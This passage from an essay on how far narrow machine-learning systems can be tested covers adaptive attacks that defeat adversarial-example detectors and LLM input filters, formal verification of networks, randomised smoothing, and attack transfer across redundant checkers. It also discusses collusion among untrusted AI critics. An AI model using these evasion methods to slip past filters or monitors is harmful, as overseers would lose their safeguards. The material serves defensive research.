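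One of these defences gave a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained it on attacked digits. The defended classifier flagged 98.5% of new attacked digits that Carlini and Wagner had made against the undefended one. They then ran the same attack on the defended classifier, and the attack succeeded every time. On average, the changes to the digits had to be only about 10% larger than for the undefended classifier.

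Another defence used a separate detector and caught 98% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra score, which is highest exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary gradient attack on this function, searching for images that get the wrong label and pass the detector, also succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10 photographs, even without a tailored attack, these two methods had to reject 40% of ordinary photographs to catch 70% of attacked ones.

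Tailored attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors had mostly learned the characteristics of particular attacks, rather than the intrinsic difference that researchers had assumed exists between attacked and natural images. Keeping a detector's parameters secret did not prevent attacks either, because an attacker could train a similar detector, find images that fooled it, and use them against the original.

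Filters for language models had the same problem in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences, several of which screen inputs with a separate detector. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

### Exact rules

A filter can also be a rule that a person writes and a computer applies exactly. A parser accepts only inputs that fit a written grammar, and a range check rejects an impossible reading, such as a negative distance. If programmers implement the rule correctly, an adversary cannot find an input that it misclassifies.

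Such rules can greatly shrink an input space. Suppose a delivery company uses a classifier to read five-digit postcodes from photographs of handwritten labels. If customers type the code instead, the company may no longer need the classifier, and a parser that accepts exactly five digits leaves only 100,000 possible inputs. A tester running a thousand a second can check them all in under two minutes.

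Format rules restrict the possible inputs much less when a system must accept photographs. Even if a filter reduced each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image to black or white, about 10⁹²⁵ images would remain. Reducing that number further would require rules that define what a photograph of a ship looks like. Email presents the same difficulty, since a parser can reject messages without a valid sender address, but a fraudulent offer can have a valid address too.

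Physical custody is another exact restriction, but it limits who can submit inputs, not what the inputs can contain. If a factory locks its camera inside a sealed machine, a stranger cannot hold an altered picture in front of it. The restriction fails if the lock fails or someone with a key abuses their access.

Filters also depend on the system being allowed to decline to answer. A mail server can hold a doubtful message for a person to inspect, but a collision-avoidance system must act when another aircraft approaches. If refusing to answer is harmful, an adversary can do damage by sending inputs that the filter rejects.

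The rules of Go already filter out illegal moves, but the adversary beats KataGo with legal ones. A stricter filter that rejected strange positions would force KataGo to resign whenever its opponent played strangely. Developers could send positions containing a ring to a different evaluator, but they would first need a reliable way to recognise rings and judge which stones are alive, and KataGo's network fails at this.

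### Solving a game completely

For some board games, people have computed a reply to every move an opponent might make. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. After computations that began in 1989, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They worked backwards from finished games to build a table of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached the table.

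To show that a player can always draw at checkers, a proof needs one good move at each of that player's turns and an answer to every legal move by the opponent. This required checking about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of all possible positions. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, however strange its opponent's moves are.

The same saving would apply to checking a Go program that always plays the same move in the same position, because testers would only have to vary the opponent's moves. But an opponent with around 350 choices per turn can play its first ten moves in about 3 × 10²⁵ ways, and the ring attack on KataGo takes more than a hundred moves.

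Chess is unsolved, but tables give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. Testers rarely have a correct answer for every input in such a large and difficult set. Without access to the tables, chess engines that beat every human player still misplay some of these endings. In one position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, far more than an engine can search. Such endings seldom arise in games between strong players, so an engine can have a very high rating and still misplay them.

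### When the adversary removes actions

Checking every position protects a system only if the adversary has to attack through the positions the system faces. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an adversary who takes legal actions away from a player. In practice, such an adversary might disable a robot's motor or withdraw a software service that an agent relies on.

Most of the experiments used small poker games. An information state is everything a player knows at one decision. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the attacked player can face only six of these states. Larger versions of Leduc poker had up to 5,531. The agents learned by playing against themselves, while the adversary learned which actions to remove at which states and always had to leave at least one action.

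In the largest game, a neural network agent lost an average of 0.09 chips per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when Kujur removed actions at random, and 3.00 when the trained adversary chose which to remove. The adversary also did more damage in ordinary Leduc poker when both methods were limited to the same number of states, about 65. The agent lost 2.32 per hand against the adversary and 1.03 under random removal. In a chase game on a five-by-five grid, removing the move "up" everywhere made no difference, because the fleeing agent found another route. An adversary that varied the removed move by position lowered the agent's average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

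Some of these losses come from the restrictions rather than from mistakes by the agent. Even a perfect poker player would lose money if forbidden to raise with a good hand, and the agents did not recover when they kept training under the restrictions. The study is therefore weaker evidence of flaws in trained agents than the attacks on KataGo, which left KataGo free to make any legal move. It does show that a small set of positions can mislead people about how much there is to check.

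If an adversary can remove actions, testers have to consider every combination of removals. In Kuhn poker, each of the six states has two actions, so the adversary can leave both, only the first or only the second. A computer can check all 3⁶, or 729, of the resulting games. With 5,531 states and only two actions in each, there would be about 10²⁶³⁹ games.

### Proving a property by cases

A neural network that takes continuous measurements has infinitely many possible inputs, so testers cannot run it on each one. They can sometimes prove a statement about all of them, because many networks consist of simple pieces. One common piece is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero:

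ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If each ReLU is fixed as on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Long-established methods can then determine whether the formula's output breaks a limit anywhere in a given range of inputs. A prover can therefore split the problem into cases by which units are on.

Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

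y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose its developers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The first ReLU is always on because x is never negative, so only the second needs to be split into cases. Without that split, a crude bound gives only y ≤ 1, which is too weak, because x can be as large as 1 and the subtracted term can be as small as 0. If the second ReLU is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x, so y is at most 0.5. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 1 − x, so y is again at most 0.5. These two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

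The number of cases can double with each ReLU, so the 300-ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of "on" and "off". The method avoids most of them by postponing the split into cases while it searches for a violation of the property. It starts by allowing each ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after it has had to repair that ReLU five times.

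Meanwhile, the method keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. When a unit's input can only be positive, or only negative, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, no input violates the property. Otherwise, the method returns an input that does.

### The aircraft networks

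The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movement of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

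Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all had gone well, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of one in 500,000 in similar encounters. Katz and colleagues did not consider this testing enough to show that a continuous network has no faults.

They checked ten properties. On 42 networks, they proved two properties that forbid the advice "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated limits. They also found an input on which one network broke a rule about when it may change its advice.

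Some of the proofs took hours. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The method proved it for 41 networks, taking about 2.7 hours per network on average, and ran out of time on the remaining four.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but a method that always found them quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

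The proof works by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Let a, b and c be inputs that are each 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 if it is false. Another combination of ReLUs can enforce the restriction to 0 and 1: for x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A network can therefore contain any list of such conditions, and finding an input that makes all its outputs come out right means solving the puzzle. Puzzles of this form, with three terms in each condition, are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

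This result concerns only the hardest networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 networks built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables each.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition compares verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a network. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The best verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on the units' values layer by layer, and split the problem into cases only where these bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds. Graphics processors let them work on many cases at once.

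For the aircraft networks, three tools decided all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding violations of the other 47. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of 3,373 queries. The table gives some of its results.

| Network's task | Numbers in the input | Queries | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
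| Aircraft collision advice | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screening sentences | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, simplified networks | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photograph classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

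The large photograph classifier has 138 million parameters, so size alone does not prevent a proof. But each proof covers only a stated set of changes to one photograph, and some of those sets let just one pixel vary. The shares in the table also don't show how robust typical networks are. For three of the image tasks, the α,β-CROWN team chose the queries and removed photographs that a simple method could settle.

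Verifiers can also find failures that an ordinary attack misses. In one set of 60 queries, the designers hid violations where gradient attacks would struggle to find them. A deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD found none, while the verifier α,β-CROWN found 45.

The most useful summary for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks that a competition participant had trained to be easy to verify. The best result was 66.04% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and 35.49% when it could change by up to 8 steps. The network with the best 8-step result labels only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

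Adversarially trained networks reach about 74% accuracy under attack at the same size of change. That figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it, whereas no attack within the limit can lower the 35.49% figure, provided the verifier is correct. Developers who want that guarantee currently have to accept a classifier that mislabels 43% of ordinary photographs.

Time limits make even these figures uncertain. At 2 steps, a wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 14.33% of the photographs. The network's true worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network's accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so nobody knows which is more robust.

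### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates without analysing a network's units. They used the averaging method that Goldwasser and colleagues later recommended as a defence against dishonest suppliers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, so each value in the image shifts by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ.

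Suppose a noisy copy gets the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. The smoothed classifier's label then stays the same for every change smaller than

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

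The formula holds because an attacker who changes the image by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. At worst, this lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The leading label stays ahead until the two probabilities are equal, and solving for r gives the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from σ, pA and pB alone.

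If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33, Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. For a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, this radius covers changing all 3,072 values by up to 5/255 each, but not changing them all by 8/255, which is a change of length 1.74.

Random sampling can establish this worst-case claim for a smoothed classifier, but not for an ordinary one, because the smoothed classifier's answer is defined by an average, which sampling can estimate. Testers estimate pA by classifying random noisy copies. If 10,000 copies all get the label "ship", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.9997. With σ at 0.5, and assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up label, the certified radius is about 1.72. A million copies with the same label would raise it only to about 2.26. There remains a small chance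 that the sample was misleading.

The guarantee covers a smaller share of the possible changes when images are larger. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for changes shorter than 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could change about 16,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph by one step each. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as research showing the limits of smoothing.

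A label with this kind of certificate is guaranteed to be stable, but it can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an attack that looks for altered images a smoothed classifier gets wrong, then applies the certification procedure to show that every image within some distance also gets the wrong label. Testers therefore need photographs with known correct labels to certify accuracy.

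### Writing down the property

Every proof needs a precise statement to prove, and people can get that statement wrong even for a network with five inputs. One of the ten properties for the aircraft networks required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks. The property later turned out to be too strict. The violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

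For images, researchers usually substitute a property that they can specify formally. They prove that small changes to the pixel values of a particular photograph of a ship do not change its label. The proof does not cover an attacker who rotates the ship or finds an unusual one.

In Go, a suitable property is easy to write: the program should never turn a winning position into a losing one. But checking it requires knowing which positions are winning, and nobody has solved the game on a full-sized board.

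The 1,080 queries about sentences show how a proof can concern something slightly different from what its users care about. The two networks in these queries recognise when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, or ask for medical advice. Their designers suggest that verified networks like these could screen inputs for larger language systems. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which represent a point in space. The designers wrote many variations of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly.

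The tools found violations in 662 boxes, even though the designers had trained the networks adversarially on those boxes. Some of the violating points may not correspond to any sentence. For the 418 boxes with proofs, an attacker might still find a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. The proof covers the small network exactly, but not the language model that produces its inputs.

### The model and the world

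A proof about the aircraft networks takes the five input numbers as given. If someone feeds the aircraft a false distance, a network can satisfy every property and still advise a turn into the other aircraft. Each property also covers only one piece of advice at a time, so proving them all does not show that a sequence of turns avoids a collision.

Engineers can include the vehicle's movement in the proof, but only as a mathematical model. In another set of competition queries, the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft had to meet a standard condition for stable flight. Two tools decided all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12. The designers had replaced the aircraft's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the tools could handle the problem. The 68 proofs therefore show that the controller stabilises the aircraft as that network models it.

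Proofs can also cover such a small range of real-world conditions that they have hardly any practical use. The competition includes classifiers that identify indoor objects from a camera that may move slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries, but the permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A network can therefore give different answers on two machines that add the same numbers in a different order, and both answers may differ from the exact calculation in the proof.

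Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in verification. For a trained network and a complete verifier, which always reaches a verdict given enough time, they searched efficiently for inputs that the verifier had wrongly ruled out. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier, one that may leave a question undecided, gives wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier has to account for rounding both in the network's calculations and in its own.

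Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. The 2026 competition accepted a counterexample as full proof of a violation only if it exactly met the original conditions when the organisers ran the network with a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results repeatable, but that a borderline case could still come out differently on a different setup.

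Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. These counts can miss errors, because the organisers rarely know the right answer and can reject a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, one tool claimed to have proved all 200 queries and received full points, although the winner had proved only 123 of them.

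The organisers hope to eventually require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. A checker only has to confirm each step, so it can be much simpler than the verifier that found the proof, and engineers are more likely to write it correctly.

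## Limited damage, redundancy and the comparison with general systems

Few trained systems have a proof covering every input an adversary could send, so anyone who deploys one should usually assume that somebody can make it fail. Narrowness may still be worth having, because a narrow system's failures might do little harm, other narrow systems might catch them, and a general system might be even harder to test.

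### What acts on the output

Someone who beats KataGo wins only a game of Go. Each of the program's outputs is a point on the board or a pass, so no position can make it delete a file or send money. Drexler argues more broadly that essentially all practical tasks have, or can have, natural limits on their scope and duration. A system with such a task gains nothing by acquiring more computers or avoiding replacement, so a fooled translation service produces a bad translation and then translates the next text.

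This is a good reason to expect that a fooled narrow system won't start doing something else, but a much weaker reason to expect that its normal outputs will be harmless when they are wrong. A malware filter has only two outputs, compared with 362 for a Go program. But if it labels a malicious program "harmless", the computer may run that program with all the access its user has. If a researcher instead uses the filter to sort suspicious files before opening them on an isolated computer, the same mistake wastes a few minutes.

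The harm from a program that labels medical scans "suspicious" or "clear" also depends on how doctors use its labels, so it can differ between two hospitals that use the same program with the same test results. If a doctor examines every scan without seeing the program's label, a false "clear" harms a patient only if the doctor makes the same mistake. If doctors see only the scans that the program labels suspicious, a false "clear" can leave a cancer untreated.

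Drexler expects developers to build broad systems by joining narrow components. His example is a self-driving car with a conversational interface, which would contain separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people say. The vision component may only output labels, but if it reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the planning component may drive the car through a junction without stopping. If a developer takes a vision component from a photo album and puts it in a car, its task is still narrow, but its errors can do more damage than they could in the album.

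Many narrow systems have outputs that matter this much. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, name fraud detection, content filters, malware detection and autonomous navigation as possible targets of adversarial inputs.

Operators can limit the damage if they can limit both the harm from one wrong answer and the number of wrong answers before someone intervenes. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read handwritten amounts on cheques. The bank automatically pays at most $500 per cheque, and a clerk reviews each account after 20 automatic payments. An attacker can take at most $10,000 through one account before the review, even if the classifier misreads every cheque. With 100 accounts the attacker could take $1 million, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. Programmers can write these limits as exact rules and check them without knowing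 anything about the classifier.

A rule like this requires some outputs that the operator can forbid without making the system useless. A malware filter has no such outputs, because no program would ever run if the filter could not answer "harmless". Its operator has to limit the damage at a later stage, for example by restricting which files a newly installed program can open.

None of these limits requires a narrow system. A general language model does little direct harm if its only output is text that a careful person reads before acting. But limits reduce a system's usefulness less when its task is narrow. A Go program is just as useful if it can only output moves, whereas a general assistant that cannot open files or send messages is much less useful to its owner.

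### Checkers with the same blind spots

If a narrow system's failures can do harm, other systems may be able to catch them. Drexler counts redundant components among the safety advantages of structured AI systems.

As with red teams, the benefit of redundancy depends on how independently the checkers fail. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. One attack in a million succeeds if their misses are independent, but almost one in 100 succeeds if the misses nearly always coincide. Even if only one attack in 1,000 has a property that fools all three, attacks succeed at least 1,000 times as often as they would with independent checkers.

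Testing each checker separately gives the same 1% in all these cases, so developers have to test the three together. By the rule of three, they would need three million attacks without a joint miss to support a claim of one in a million. Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs and any one of them can block an input, the three together block up to 6% of harmless inputs.

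Drexler's most detailed argument for diversity concerns deliberate collusion. He asks whether several highly capable systems, none trustworthy alone, could give trustworthy answers by criticising one another's proposals. He argues that collusion is fragile when there are many systems with different histories and objectives, when each makes a single decision without remembering earlier ones, and when any one critic can expose a deceptive answer. He concludes that adding more untrusted systems can make the combined system safer.

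These conditions give much less protection against shared blind spots. Colluding systems need a way to coordinate, but two classifiers can mislabel the same picture without communication, memory or a common objective.

### How often attacks transfer

An adversarial input transfers when it is made to fool one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this in 2013 by dividing the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and training networks on each. They then found the smallest changes that made a network trained on one half misclassify each test digit. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5% to 8% of these altered digits, compared with about 2% of unaltered ones.

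When the researchers made the same changes about 1.6 times as large, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of inputs. The smallest successful change only just crosses the first network's boundary between two labels, so it can fail on the second network if that network's boundary is slightly different. A larger change in the same direction often crosses both boundaries.

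Papernot and colleagues used larger changes and trained models on five separate sets of 10,000 digits. At least 49% of the attacks on one neural network fooled another. For logistic regression, a simple method that scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values, the figure was above 94%.

They also trained five models with five different techniques and took a majority vote. This is close to what advocates of redundancy recommend, because the techniques have little in common. One compares a new digit with the most similar training examples, while another applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixels. The vote was still wrong on up to 44% of attacks, although nobody had designed an attack against the vote itself. The choice of technique did make a difference, and the neural network was best at resisting attacks developed on the other techniques, with error rates from under 1%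 to 38%.

An attacker can exploit transfer without access to the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classification services, run by Amazon and Google, and trained substitute models on the answers. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of the inputs designed to fool the substitutes, and the Google classifier misclassified 89%.

More recent measurements on photographs vary widely. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker full access to one system but no access to the target, not even through queries. They used only photographs that every system in a comparison labelled correctly before the attack. They also tested purifiers, which are meant to remove adversarial changes by blurring, compressing or partly regenerating an image before it reaches a classifier.

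| Systems | Size of change, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Digit networks, separate training data (Szegedy and colleagues) | About 0.06 on average | 5–8% |
| The same networks, enlarged changes | 0.1 on average | 22–50% |
| Digit networks, separate training data (Papernot and colleagues) | Up to 0.3 | At least 49% |
| Ordinary photograph classifiers (Wang, Zheng and colleagues) | Up to 0.016 | 3–14%, depending on the attack |
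| The same classifiers | Up to 0.063 | 6–72%, depending on the attack |
| Eight purifiers, attacked through a ninth | Up to 0.016 | 58–96% |

The results look bad for combining purifiers, but all nine fed the same classifier, which must have made transfer easier. The shared classifier can't be the whole explanation, because attacks made through a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7% to 16% of the time against four of the five purifiers that regenerate images.

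Adversarial training may also make networks' remaining weaknesses more alike. An average of 5.8% of attacks transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, which is low but substantial given that direct attacks succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. By comparison, only 0.4% of attacks on an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to stay sensitive to the same parts of a picture.

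Hardened models are also useful to attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models transferred better to other models than those made with ordinary models. A company that publishes a hardened checker may therefore be giving attackers a better model for developing attacks on other systems.

The number of possible labels affects whether comparing checkers can reveal an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes research showing that attacks that fool one model often fool a second, but rarely make it choose the wrong label the attacker wanted. If an attack on a ten-class classifier makes one checker answer "truck" and another "frog", the disagreement warns the operator. A malware filter has only two possible answers, so two filters fooled by the same malicious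 file will both label it harmless.

### Combining checkers

The best argument for redundancy relies on using many very different checkers. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Two or three transformations were rarely enough to handle every kind of attack, but the classifiers in a larger and more varied collection could make up for one another's weaknesses.

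Some pairs of models also have very few failures in common. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested attacks on each of eight classifiers meant for elections against the others. The lowest transfer rate for any pair was 0.6%, and this measure includes any mistakes the second classifier would have made without the attack.

Attackers may find it hard to exploit the overlap when they cannot see the second checker. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. This unpredictability protects a system from an attacker who has only one attempt, but an attacker who can submit thousands of inputs needs only one that passes every check.

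Attackers who know about all the checkers don't have to rely on transfer, because they can search for an input that fools every checker at once. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences makes such a search much harder. They combined three published detectors of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. They then attacked the combination with the method that Carlini and Wagner had used on single detectors, this time trying to keep the highest of the three detector scores low.

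Without any detector, fooling the classifier took an average change of 0.11, measured as Euclidean length. With all three detectors, it took 0.18, about 60% more. The detectors made the attack harder, but nobody would see even the larger change, which is less than one step out of 255 per value when spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values.

He and colleagues then tested whether images made to evade one detector also evaded the others. Of the images made to evade the first detector, 43% also evaded the second and 96% evaded the third, so at least 39% must have evaded all three, even though the attacker had considered only one. Adding the third detector to the first would therefore have caught almost nothing new. But images made to evade the third detector evaded the others only about a fifth of the time, so adding the first detector would have caught most of them.

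He and colleagues also attacked a group of classifiers designed to complement one another. To recognize the ten handwritten digits, the group used one generalist and 20 specialists, each trained on a different subset of the digits. Some specialists concentrated on digits that attackers can most easily make a classifier confuse with one another. The developers hoped that no single image could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists in the same way. For every image tested, the researchers found a change that fooled all of these classifiers into choosing a randomly selected wrong digit. On average, this change was 81% larger than the one needed to fool a single classifier.

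These results cover only a few defences from one period, and the attacker knew every parameter. But they involve many narrow components with different training, the kind of arrangement that redundancy depends on. The extra protection was far less than multiplying the components' failure rates would suggest.

Checks are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. All three detectors examined the same pixels, so the attacker controlled all their input. If a car compares its camera's reading of a sign with a stored map, an attacker must alter both the sign and the map. A company can use one filter to examine a program's file and another to monitor what the program does on an isolated computer. Drexler recommends giving different systems different information to prevent collusion. This also helps against outside attackers, as long as they cannot control all the sources.

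### Are general systems harder to test?

A weaker version of the testability claim is that narrow systems are easier to test than general ones, even if nobody can test either completely. A general language model may translate letters, write software and answer medical questions. Its developers cannot list every use in advance, and a good result on one task may be weak evidence of how well the model will do on another.

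Suppose testers can check 10,000 answers. If a narrow system gets them all right, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the testers instead spread the 10,000 answers evenly over 1,000 tasks that a general system performs, they can check only ten per task. Even if all ten are correct, the error rate on that task could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level. Unless the testers have reason to think that success on one task carries over to others, they know very little about the error rate on any of the tasks.

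If the general system is split into 1,000 narrow services, testing each one with 10,000 answers still takes ten million answers. There are also 999,000 possible connections between the services, if any service can supply any other. Only a few of these will be in use, but each one can change the inputs that a service receives. Testing the components alone would miss failures that the connections cause, but Drexler also allows for tests of the whole system.

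A narrow system needs less testing when a customer wants only one service. A hospital that buys a translation program has no reason to test its ability to write software, provided the program really lacks that ability. A service built on a general language model may have it, and might follow instructions hidden in a document. Narrowness therefore reduces the number of different failures that testers have to look for, though it may not make any one of them rarer.

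Narrow tasks also tend to have clearer definitions of failure, which makes it easier to search for failures automatically, but this advantage varies by task. Doctors sometimes disagree about what a scan shows, so testers of a medical-image reader may first have to settle which answers count as wrong. Clear definitions also help attackers, who can automate the same search.

Being easier to test also doesn't necessarily make a system harder to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked both photograph classifiers and a much more general system, in which a language model answers questions about pictures. With changes of at most 4 steps out of 255, direct attacks fooled an ordinary classifier every time but made the general system answer wrongly only 35% of the time. Direct attacks succeeded 14% to 42% of the time against classifiers that had received adversarial training, and 13% to 14% of the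 time against the general system when its image-processing part had received such training.

The researchers did not design these figures as a comparison, although at face value they favour the general system. The two kinds of system were tested on different pictures, could be wrong in different ways and faced different numbers of attack steps. The attacker could change only the picture, whereas a real user of the general system could also change the question. A fair comparison would give both systems the same pictures and the same list of allowed answers, and let the attacker adapt to each. It would then have to repeat the attack and let the attacker change the question too, because only the general system accepts one.
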